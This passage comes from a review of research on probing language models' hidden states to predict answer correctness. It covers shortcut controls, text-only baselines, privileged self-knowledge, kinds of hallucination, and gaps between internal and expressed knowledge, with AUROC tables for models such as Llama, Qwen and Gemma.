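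The control also needs changes before it can test probes of knowledge. It works for words because the same words recur in the test data, whereas most factual questions appear only once. A random label for a question about Australia's capital doesn't help a probe with a question about Chile's, so any probe would score about 50% on new questions. The random labels have to be attached to something that recurs, such as a topic or a position in the text.

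*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for a hidden state's position in the model's written reasoning. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from that reasoning into another run will make the run succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the success labels among states at the same position and trained new probes on them. The original probes' AUROC was higher by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

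Comparing against shuffled labels doesn't reveal every shortcut. If a model fails more often on history questions, a probe that detects only the topic will still do better on real labels than on shuffled ones.

### What the question gives away

In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) looked for shortcuts of this kind in popular datasets. One is question format. In Mintaka, a set of factual questions, Llama 3 8B answered 73% of yes-or-no questions correctly but only 40% of those with a numerical answer. Incomplete answer keys create another shortcut. The key for ParaRel, a collection of facts in 31 domains, accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. Because the key marks many correct answers wrong, a probe can learn to predict failure whenever a question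 asks about someone's field of work.

Some datasets meant to test self-knowledge have labels that depend only on the question. SelfAware, for example, labels "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable. That label is the same for a model of any size, so recognising such questions requires reading comprehension but no information about what the model knows.

To measure the combined effect of all shortcuts, Seo and colleagues used a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, which turns a question into a vector but is too small to store many facts. They trained a classifier on these vectors to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. They then repeated the comparison after making changes to each dataset. For HotpotQA, they removed yes-or-no and similar questions. For ParaRel and Explain (a set of requests for descriptions), they tested on domains absent from training.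 For Mintaka, they did both. The table gives AUROCs.

| Dataset | Probe | Text only | Difference | Probe, after changes | Text only, after changes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | 0.81 | 0.68–0.70 | 0.10–0.12 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Mintaka | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Explain | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.07 |

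The probe's AUROC of 0.89 on ParaRel is less impressive given that a classifier with no access to Llama reaches 0.83. The changes lowered both scores on every dataset. Losing shortcuts explains only part of the probes' decline, because a test on new domains also requires them to transfer, which probes often fail to do.

Seo and colleagues interpret the remaining difference as the model's awareness of its own knowledge. This interpretation assumes that the two contributions to AUROC are additive and that the small encoder captures everything relevant in the question. A larger model might detect a question's difficulty from cues the encoder misses, so the difference could overstate what is specific to Llama.

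Output probabilities transferred better to new domains than the probe did. When Seo and colleagues instructed Llama to answer in one word, a score based on the probabilities of the first answer token had an AUROC of 0.76 on the changed version of Mintaka and 0.73 on that of ParaRel, compared with 0.73 and 0.70 for the probe. The score may have transferred better because a single number can carry little information about a question's topic.

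### Predicting one model's success from another

A second language model is a stronger control than a small encoder because it can pick up nearly everything in the question that the first model can. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether a given model would answer an MMLU question correctly. Without seeing the answer, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's success equally well, with 78.2%. Accuracy is a poor measure here because Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would have been about as accurate.

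When the predictors could read the answers, Qwen judged both models' answers better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the correct answers. They also trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B on the past successes and failures of eight models. It predicted whether Llama 3.1 8B's answers were right with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.86 for a predictor trained only on Llama's record. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 0.87 and 0.81. Xiao and colleagues conclude that predicting correctness is a skill that transfers between models and doesn't rely on introspection. But their predictors read text, and fine-tuning changes the whole network, so these experiments don't show what a frozen model's hidden states contain.

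Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether models have privileged knowledge, meaning information about a model's success that its own hidden states contain and other models' do not. They used Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two of mathematics problems (MATH and GSM1K). For each target model, they trained linear probes to predict whether it would answer correctly. One probe used the target model's own hidden states at the end of the question, and others used the hidden states of the remaining models. They also compared these with a probe on an embedding model, which produces vectors but doesn't answer questions.

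On the full test sets, the target's own hidden states offered no general advantage. Llama's and Qwen's own probes did about as well as the best outside probe on facts, and no model's own probe had an advantage in mathematics. Gemma's own probes were ahead by about 0.02 on facts. But Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models, so its probes' lead on facts could reflect better representations of the questions.

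### How agreement hides private information

Ashuach and colleagues noticed a problem with this comparison. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on 72 to 83% of questions, depending on the dataset. A probe on Gemma's hidden states can therefore predict Llama's success fairly well by detecting whether Gemma knows the answer. The following invented example shows how this agreement between models could hide private information. Model A is the target, and each probe predicts whether A will succeed.

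| Capital of | Model A | Model B | Prediction from A's states | Prediction from B's states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Japan | Right | Right | Wrong (mistaken) | Right |
| Palau | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Burundi | Wrong | Wrong | Right (mistaken) | Wrong |
| Australia | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong (mistaken) |
| Turkey | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right (mistaken) |

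Both probes predict four of the six results correctly, so an ordinary test would show no advantage for A's states. The probe on B's states succeeds only because A and B usually agree. On Australia and Turkey, where A and B disagree, the probe on A's states is right both times and the probe on B's states is wrong both times.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all questions but scored them only on those where the two models disagreed. Retraining on the disagreements would have invalidated the test, because on those questions A is right exactly when B is wrong. A probe on B's states could score perfectly by learning to detect B's success and reversing the prediction, without any information from A.

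The table gives the AUROC of the target's own probe minus that of the best outside probe, averaged over layers. Each range covers the datasets of one kind.

| Target model | Facts, all questions | Facts, disagreements | Mathematics, all questions | Mathematics, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.017 to 0.021 | 0.023 to 0.034 | −0.025 to −0.006 | −0.035 to −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.012 to 0.002 | 0.018 to 0.032 | −0.014 to −0.005 | −0.011 to 0.012 |
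| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 to −0.005 | 0.015 to 0.016 | −0.011 to 0.000 | −0.060 to −0.004 |

On disagreements about facts, the target's own probe was ahead in all nine cases, and each difference was statistically significant. The paper summarises the advantage as about 5%, which is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the target's own probe covers:

(own AUROC − best outside AUROC) / (1 − best outside AUROC).

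For Gemma on TriviaQA, the AUROC difference of 0.034 is 6.8% of the distance between chance (0.5) and a perfect score (1.0), which implies AUROCs of about 0.53 and 0.50. Most scores on the disagreements were between 0.5 and 0.6, so even the better probes only slightly outperformed guessing. Probes with one hidden layer gave similar results.

The test also puts outside probes at somewhat of a disadvantage. If a probe on B's states partly detects B's own success, its predictions will tend to be wrong wherever the models disagree, as in the invented example. Ashuach and colleagues argue that harder questions alone can't explain the result, because the outside probes lost more accuracy than the target's own. But the way they selected the questions would also produce that pattern. The embedding model is a better check because it has no answers of its own whose correctness a probe could detect.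 The targets' own probes also beat the embedding model's probe on factual disagreements.

The advantage was near zero in the early layers, became reliably positive from about layer 10 to 15, and grew towards the end of the network, as one would expect if it came from retrieving a fact. In a follow-up analysis that chose the best layer instead of averaging across layers, the advantage on factual disagreements was 0.03 to 0.08 for the three models. Qwen-3-32B, the one larger model tested, had layer-averaged advantages of 0.022 on TriviaQA and 0.015 on HotpotQA but none on Mintaka.

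The lack of an advantage in mathematics makes sense if a problem's difficulty depends on its structure, which any capable model can detect, whereas two models may have learned quite different facts. The evidence for GSM1K is limited because each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems.

Much of what the probes share seems to be familiarity with a subject. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, listed after the words "This text discusses", and trained new probes on the target's hidden states for these texts. On the three factual datasets, the new probes kept 54 to 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance. They kept 76% on MATH, where words such as "eigenvalue" indicate the topic, and none on GSM1K, whose problems are about everyday things such as savings accounts.

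### Errors that resemble successful recall

Even a signal that is private to a model may show only that the model has retrieved something about the subject, not that its answer is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) test this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* by separating two kinds of error.

Cheang and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama was born in Honolulu, but his name often appears near Chicago in training text, so the model is using a real association to give a wrong answer. They call this an associated hallucination. If the model completes the same sentence about the little-known Brenda Johnston with "Portland", it probably has no information about her and has produced a plausible city. They call this an unassociated hallucination.

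Their dataset contains 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Llama 3 8B completed 3,506 of them correctly. To sort its errors, the researchers blocked attention to the person's name and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the output probabilities changed. They classed an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. This gave 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors. Mistral 7B's results were similar.

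They then tested how well several measures separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives AUROCs.

| Measure | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
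| Sampling agreement | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

All the measures detected unassociated errors well and associated ones poorly, because the hidden states for associated errors resembled those for correct answers in how they were spread out. By layer 25 of Llama, the average cosine similarity within each of these two groups was about 0.2. The hidden states for unassociated errors stayed closer together, at about 0.5, probably because they mostly reflected shared wording. Orgad and colleagues' probes were similarly poor at detecting errors that a model repeats.

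Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because Cheang and colleagues selected these errors for their strong dependence on the name, as they acknowledge in the case of attention. As a more independent check, they corrupted the hidden states at the name and at the last token, and found that corrupting either affected associated errors about as much as correct answers.

Familiarity explains much of the probes' success on unassociated errors. A person's Wikipedia page views, which can be counted without access to the model, separated Llama's unassociated errors from its correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.93 for the best probe. Unassociated errors made up 94% of Llama's answers about the least popular people and 34% about the most popular. Associated errors, which probes miss, rose from 1% to 14%, so they are more common for the people users are most likely to ask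 about.

Training a model to decline questions ran into the same difficulty. After Llama learned to refuse prompts that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new prompts of that kind, but only 28% of prompts that led to associated errors and 29.5% of prompts it would have answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate on prompts leading to such errors to only 33%.

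An AUROC of 0.69 is still better than chance, so the hidden states contain some information that separates associated errors from correct answers. However, Cheang and colleagues did not compare their probes with a text-only baseline, and the model could get some of the four kinds of question right more often than others. Some of the remaining signal might come from that difference.

### Preferred answers and true answers

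A probe that reads a finished answer may detect how strongly the model favours that answer. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that probes of correctness, social bias and safety mainly detect this preference. An answer basin is the set of all texts the model could write that give the same answer, such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra". Its mass is the total probability of those texts.

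According to the hypothesis, the hidden state at the end of the question reflects how concentrated the probability is on a few answers, and the hidden state at the end of an answer reflects that answer's probability relative to the alternatives. Yu and colleagues measure concentration as the chance that two sampled answers agree, which is the sum of the squared probabilities. If Canberra has a probability of 0.7, Sydney 0.2 and Melbourne 0.1, the concentration is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54.

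They tested both parts on four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. Given two new questions, linear probes identified the one with the more concentrated answers 63 to 78% of the time. To test the second part, they trained correctness probes on pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The model strongly preferred the right answer in every training pair in one condition and the wrong answer in the other. The labels marked the right answer as correct in both conditions.

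In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, probes trained on the first set of pairs chose the right answer more often than a baseline that used the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, and probes trained on the second set chose it less often than the baseline. If hidden states contained a strong signal of truth separate from the model's preferences, probes should have learned to find it from either set.

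Yu and colleagues also trained probes using only pairs of wrong answers, and the probes learned which answer in each pair the model preferred. The table shows how often these probes then picked the right answer to new questions from ARC-Challenge.

| Model | Average log-probability | Probe trained only on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56% | 81% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 70% |
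| Gemma 3 12B | 65% | 83% |

These probes were trained without truth labels. They could find right answers because the models usually prefer them, so a high score on an ordinary test is weak evidence that a probe detects truth. The preferences came from the models' scores for multiple-choice options, which often identify the right answer better than the average log-probability does. The large gains in the table therefore don't show that the hidden states contain more information than the output.

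The experiments are less decisive about what a model "believes". A model that takes a falsehood to be true will usually prefer it as an answer too, so probes of belief and probes of preference would give the same results, including the reversal when the training pairs conflict with the model's preferences. To separate the two, experiments would need cases where a model prefers an answer for another reason, such as an instruction to lie. Most of these experiments also used fixed lists of answers, where masses are easy to compute.

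### What remains of self-knowledge

The claim that probes detect truth in general has the weakest support. Besides the failures under rewording and on new tasks described earlier, probes have trouble with wrong answers based on real associations, and their predictions can reverse when the model's preferences conflict with the labels. In mathematics, there is no good evidence that a model's hidden states before it answers predict its success better than another model's hidden states do.

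For factual recall, the evidence still supports a narrower claim that a model's hidden states at the end of a question contain some information about whether it will answer correctly. Other models' hidden states don't fully supply this information. The advantage of using the model's own states is small, and the evidence comes mainly from three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. This advantage probably reflects whether the model has retrieved something about the subject, given the layers where it appears and its absence in mathematics. Combining the two main experiments would test this. If retrieval explains the advantage, a probe on the model's own states should outperform probes on other models' states at separating correct answers from unassociated errors, but not from associated ones.

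A probe can be useful even if it relies on information that other models' hidden states also contain. To flag doubtful answers from a closed commercial model, someone could train a classifier on an open model's hidden states, and might lose little accuracy on questions like those in training. Shortcuts matter more when the questions differ from those in training, because a probe that has learned that Llama is weak on history may wrongly flag a history question that Llama can answer.

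Most of these controls apply to probes that read only the question. Question difficulty cannot explain how a probe such as Kirin's distinguishes right from wrong answers to the same question, but the wording of the answers or the model's preference between them might. These probes therefore need controls that account for the answer (text-only baselines that read the answer are covered later).

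## Comparisons of internal knowledge with expressed knowledge

Orgad and colleagues used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers and found that it sometimes picked the right answer to a question the model got wrong. Many researchers conclude from such cases that language models know more than they express. Whether that follows depends on whether expressed knowledge includes a model's output probabilities or only its written answer. A written answer reflects only a small part of the information in those probabilities, so a probe could beat the written answer without providing any information beyond them.

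### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a definition of knowledge that applies to outputs and hidden states alike. Take a question, list plausible answers, and form every possible pair of a right and a wrong answer. The model's knowledge, according to a given scoring method, is

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

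The full definition also averages K over different wordings of the question, but the experiments used only one. Knowledge is external if the scores come from output probabilities and internal if they come from hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

The table shows invented scores for five answers to a question about Australia's capital.

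| Answer | Right? | Output probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | No | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Canberra | Yes | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Melbourne | No | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Canberra, ACT | Yes | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Perth | No | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Pairing each of the two right answers ("Canberra" and "Canberra, ACT") with each of the three wrong ones (Sydney, Melbourne and Perth) gives six pairs, and K is the fraction in which the right answer scores higher. By output probability, "Canberra" scores higher than Melbourne and Perth, and "Canberra, ACT" scores higher than only Perth, so K is 3/6, or 0.50. The probe puts only one pair in the wrong order ("Canberra, ACT" and Sydney), so its K is 5/6, or about 0.83. The relative gap is (5/6 − 3/6)/(3/6), or about 67%.

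K is like an AUROC computed within a single question, so a probe can't raise K by detecting that a question is easy. This removes one of the main shortcuts that control experiments are used to detect.

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they generated one answer by greedy decoding and sampled 1,000 more at temperature 1. They added the reference answer if it was missing, and a language model graded all the answers. The external scores were the answer's probability, its length-adjusted probability, and P(True). The internal score came from a linear probe applied to the model's internal representation of the question and answer together. The probe's training facts shared no subjects or answers with the test facts.

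The probe had the highest average K in all 12 combinations of model and kind of fact. Its relative lead over the best external score averaged 40%, with 14% for Llama, 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma. A smaller test of Qwen3-32B, with 200 samples per question, found a lead of 12.5%. P(True) was the best external score in every case. It did especially well for Llama, where the probe's lead would have been considerably larger if the researchers had used only the probability of each answer as the external score.

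### Right answers missing from 1,000 samples

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet in 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer even though the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% of questions when counting only cases where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

In one example, the researchers asked Gemma which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. Its sampled answers included "Volvo" but never the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". Two right and four wrong answers made eight pairs, and K was 3/8 for answer probability, 5/8 for P(True) and 8/8 for the probe, which ranked both right answers above all the wrong ones. The probe's scores were still poor as probabilities. It gave "Volvo Buses" only 0.465,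 so a cutoff of 0.5 would have excluded that answer.

A perfect order can also arise by chance, since a random ranking puts one right answer above four wrong ones a fifth of the time. The 9% figure is therefore more convincing for questions that drew many different wrong answers. The probe is unlikely to have learned only what the model prefers to say, because such a probe would probably have given low scores to answers the model never produced. Its training data could have taught it those preferences, since the right answers were ones the model gave when always picking the most probable token, while the wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling.

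The practical gain was small. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, while choosing the most probable answer gave 22.3%. Adding the reference answer to the candidates raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%. Generating better candidates could therefore matter more than improving how one is chosen.

### A model that always answers yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested how much of the gap between internal and expressed knowledge requires access to hidden states. They gave Qwen3-0.6B a list of premises and a conclusion, and asked it to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. The 600 valid conclusions came from 30 proof structures, each written out in 20 topics. They paired each valid conclusion with an invalid one that differed by a single change in meaning,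 such as an added negation or two swapped names.

The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50%. It also answered YES to 503 more invalid conclusions that the researchers generated by fixed rules. But a linear probe trained on 29 proof structures and tested on the remaining one had an AUROC of 0.964 and classified 89.8% of the conclusions correctly.

The model's answers alone appeared to reflect almost none of what it had computed. Villuri and colleagues then found that the logit margin, the YES logit minus the NO logit, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, with no training and no access to earlier hidden states. The model favoured YES every time, but more strongly when the conclusion was valid.

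Six invented margins show how this can happen.

| Follows from the premises? | Margin | Answer if the threshold is 0 | Answer if the threshold is 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 4.1 | YES | YES |
| Yes | 3.6 | YES | YES |
| No | 3.1 | YES (wrong) | YES (wrong) |
| Yes | 2.8 | YES | YES |
| No | 2.4 | YES (wrong) | NO |
| No | 2.0 | YES (wrong) | NO |

The model picks whichever word has the higher logit, which is equivalent to setting a threshold of 0 on the margin between the two logits. All six margins are positive, so it gives the same answer every time and gets only three conclusions right. However, the valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.89. The margins average 3.0 with a standard deviation of about 0.7, which puts the average 4.3 standard deviations above the threshold. Raising the threshold to 2.6 makes five of the six answers right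 without changing the order of the margins.

In the real data, the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on 29 of the 30 proof structures, applied it to the remaining one, and repeated this for every structure. Changing only the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and needed no labels, but it required knowing that half of the conclusions were valid, which a user would rarely know. An existing correction, which estimates a model's bias from prompts with placeholder content, reached only 55.9% accuracy.

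Worked examples had about the same effect as a new threshold. When the researchers put four solved problems in the prompt, the average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 82%. The margin's AUROC barely changed (0.880 to 0.893), so the examples helped mainly by shifting the margins. They also changed the ranking of the margins somewhat (the rank correlation between margins with and without examples was 0.79). Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any threshold on the original margins could achieve. The written reasoning therefore probably added computation as well as moving the threshold.

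The threshold also changes with the wording of the prompt. Villuri and colleagues varied the phrasing, answer labels and option order for five models from three families. In the 90 configurations with meaningful labels, accuracy tended to be lower the further the average margin was from zero (rank correlation −0.93). This is partly arithmetic, because margins that are all on one side of zero always give 50% accuracy on a balanced test. But the margins' AUROC varied much less between prompts than accuracy did, which supports the idea that wording mostly moved the threshold.

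The other 30 configurations used arbitrary letters as labels, and some failed in a different way. For one order of the options, Qwen3-4B's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, so it ranked nearly every pair backwards, which moving a threshold can't fix.

### A smaller lead in larger models

The researchers repeated the logic test on two larger Qwen3 models.

| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
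|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when choosing only between YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead in AUROC, before rounding | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The largest model's written answers were worse than the middle-sized model's because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO, though its margins were fine.

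Villuri and colleagues describe the information that only a probe can recover as real but thin. But the probe's lead shrinks in larger models partly because their margins leave little room for improvement. The 4-billion-parameter model's margin was 0.021 short of a perfect AUROC, and the probe closed nearly half of that gap, compared with about two thirds of the gap for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. The probe also correctly judged 63% of the 82 conclusions that the 4-billion-parameter model misjudged. Harder problems, on which the larger models' margins made more errors, would show whether the probe's advantage disappears as models grow.

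### Three diagnoses and a maze

Comparing the margin with a probe gives three possible diagnoses for a model whose answers are no better than chance.

| Diagnosis | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A new threshold, or a prompt that shifts the margins |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | A method that uses hidden states |
| Absent | Low | Low | Neither |

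Real cases can involve both miscalibration and concealment. On the logic problems, the smallest model showed both, but mostly miscalibration. A failed linear probe also doesn't prove that information is absent, because the hidden states could contain it in a form that such a probe can't read.

A high probe score also doesn't establish that the model has computed whether a conclusion follows from its premises. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises and trained a new probe on the conclusions alone, its AUROC was still 0.817, presumably because many of the altered conclusions sounded implausible. For conclusions altered by swapping roles, which kept the same words, AUROC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so some of the signal did depend on the premises.

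To rule out plausibility altogether, the researchers built a maze task. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes moves such as three units left and two units up, and the model's task is to determine whether the ant ends at a given position. Every wrong position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so the position alone doesn't indicate whether it is correct. A probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500.

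Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. The table gives AUROCs.

| Task | Margin | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Maze, 2 or 3 moves | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| Maze, 4 to 6 moves | 0.538 | 0.581 |

Villuri and colleagues conclude that the model lacks the relevant information for the longer paths, since neither measure is far above chance. The shorter paths fit their overall conclusion less well. There the probe outperforms the margin by 0.118, a larger gap than on the logic problems, and the margin captures less than half of what the probe detects above chance. So in the task with the strictest control, a substantial part of a weak signal was missing from the output. Results for the next larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, were more like those on the logic problems. Its margin had an AUROC of 0.799, and a new threshold raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

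### Answers that look wrong

Unlike one-word verdicts, longer answers often contain stylistic clues to whether they are right, as Villuri and colleagues found when they had models write their own conclusions to the logic problems. They trained an answer-text baseline on ten visible features of each conclusion, such as its length, format and completeness. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this baseline predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947 under strict grading, compared with 0.818 for a probe of the hidden states. Combining the two predicted correctness no better than the baseline alone. Many of the wrong answers were fragments or unfinished sentences, which can be spotted without access to the model.

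Two language models assigned those grades. When the researchers instead graded answers by keyword overlap, the probe's AUROC was 0.856 and the baseline's was 0.870. Keyword-based grades depend partly on wording, so any classifier that detects wording will score higher on them, even on new proof structures.

These results are a strong reason to include a text baseline whenever answers are long. They are less relevant to short factual answers. If the question is what the capital of Australia is, "Canberra" and "Sydney" are both complete one-word answers, and their length doesn't show which is correct.

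### Gaps on multiple-choice questions

Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained two linear probes on the same hidden states, a knowledge probe to predict the right option and a prediction probe to predict the option the model would choose. The table shows the models' accuracy and how many percentage points higher the knowledge probe's accuracy was. The last column shows how often Llama and its knowledge probe chose the same option.

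| Questions | Qwen2.5 7B | Probe's gain | Llama 3.1 8B | Probe's gain | Agreement, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 90.9% | 0.0 | 85.0% | +0.2 | 98.0% |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 72.3% | −0.3 | 75.7% | 0.0 | 96.4% |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 65.2% | +0.2 | 54.7% | +0.2 | 91.1% |
| MMLU, social sciences | 78.8% | +0.2 | 74.0% | −0.6 | 90.5% |
| MMLU, humanities | 59.9% | +2.6 | 58.6% | +3.4 | 77.9% |
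| GSM8K | 47.8% | +2.5 | 32.6% | +4.1 | 53.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 58.8% | +21.3 | 56.7% | +19.6 | 62.1% |
| BBQ, age | 83.2% | +9.3 | 59.9% | +29.3 | 59.2% |

The gap was therefore near zero on ARC-Challenge and two of the three MMLU groups, and small on the third, the humanities. MMLU's science and mathematics questions give the most informative result because Llama got 45% of them wrong, which left the knowledge probe many chances to improve on the model's choices. The probe still picked the same option as the model 91% of the time, which suggests that the hidden states contained little accessible knowledge beyond what the model already used.

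The two probes' scores were also correlated on these questions. In slides for the paper, Park and colleagues report correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 on benchmarks with small gaps and 0.61 to 0.68 on benchmarks with large gaps.

The large gap on BBQ, a test of social bias, might resemble the threshold failure. "Undetermined" is the right answer to about half of its questions, but Llama chose it only 13 to 27% of the time on the two BBQ sets, compared with 38 to 51% for the probes. A probe trained on correct answers learns how often each kind of option is right. Adding a fixed bonus to Llama's score for "undetermined" might close much of the gap, as a new threshold did for YES and NO. Comparing the probes with these corrected scores would test this.

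Park and colleagues also developed a method called KAPPA, which changes the hidden state so that the prediction probe's scores match the knowledge probe's:

h′ = h + W(WᵀW)⁻¹(k − p).

Here W contains the prediction probe's weights, and k and p are the scores that the knowledge and prediction probes give to the options. This is the smallest change to h that makes the scores match. Applying it at six layers raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%, close to the knowledge probe's 76.3%. Qwen's accuracy rose only from 58.8% to 64.1%, far below its knowledge probe's 80.1%.

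These gains show that the edited directions influence the model's choice. The knowledge probe, trained on labelled answers, determines which option the edit favours, so the gains are not independent evidence that the model knew the answer. The subspaces transferred poorly between most datasets, though there was some success between tasks that require similar skills.

Changing the output format can affect measured accuracy more than using a probe does. Qwen answered 47.8% of the GSM8K questions correctly in multiple-choice form, and the knowledge probe reached 50.3%. Qwen got 91.6% right when it wrote its own answers without seeing options. The hidden state before the answer evidently lacked much of what the model could work out by writing. For factual recall, multiple choice can give better results, since the near misses in *The Shape of Wisdom* were questions that models got right only when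 they saw the options.

### Two versions of one paper

The choice of output measure can reverse a paper's conclusion. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, argued for a large gap between internal and expressed knowledge. For each of 50 questions, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state for the wrong answers from the hidden state for the right answer. They averaged these differences to get a single direction, then scored new answers by how far their hidden states lay along it.

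The output baseline was cloze scoring, which uses the length-adjusted probability the model gives each answer's text after the question, without showing it the other options. The direction beat this baseline by 10 to 32 percentage points on ARC-Challenge and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA.

The current version, which has "Mostly Not" in its title, also compares the direction with the model's probabilities for lettered options. The direction did worse than the best of these baselines in all 36 comparisons but beat cloze scoring in 34.

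Cloze scoring is a weak baseline because it penalises right answers with unusual wording and doesn't let the model compare the options. Combining the figures from the earlier version with those from Park and colleagues shows how much these flaws matter.

| Method | ARC-Challenge, Llama 3.1 8B | ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5 7B | TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloze scoring | 46% | 48% | 29% | 40% |
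| Armstrong and colleagues' direction | 59% | 80% | 80% | 81% |
| Choice from labelled options | 85% | 91% | 57% | 59% |
| Park and colleagues' knowledge probe | 85% | 91% | 76% | 80% |

The two studies differ in their prompts and in the number of options, so small differences between their results mean little. But on ARC-Challenge, the apparent hidden knowledge disappears when the prompt lists the options and the model chooses between them. On TruthfulQA, the same change closes roughly half of the gap, leaving about 20 points.

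The 20-point gap might reflect knowledge that the models fail to use, or it might come partly from style. TruthfulQA's wrong answers are common misconceptions, and its right answers may differ from them in tone as well as in truth. Armstrong and colleagues describe the direction for TruthfulQA as separating calibrated answers from overconfident ones. A text-only classifier trained on the same answers would show how much of the gap comes from style.

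### Labels that a model does not state

Gaps between probes and outputs can also occur outside factual knowledge. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) examined whether models represent what a user's request requires. They gave 920 requests to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each request has three labels, which record whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it asks for a change such as a booking.

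| Method | Requests with all three labels right |
|---|---|
| Probes of the hidden states | 92.5–94.8% |
| Text-only classifiers | 83.3–86.0% |
| The models' own labels | 54.3–69.5% |

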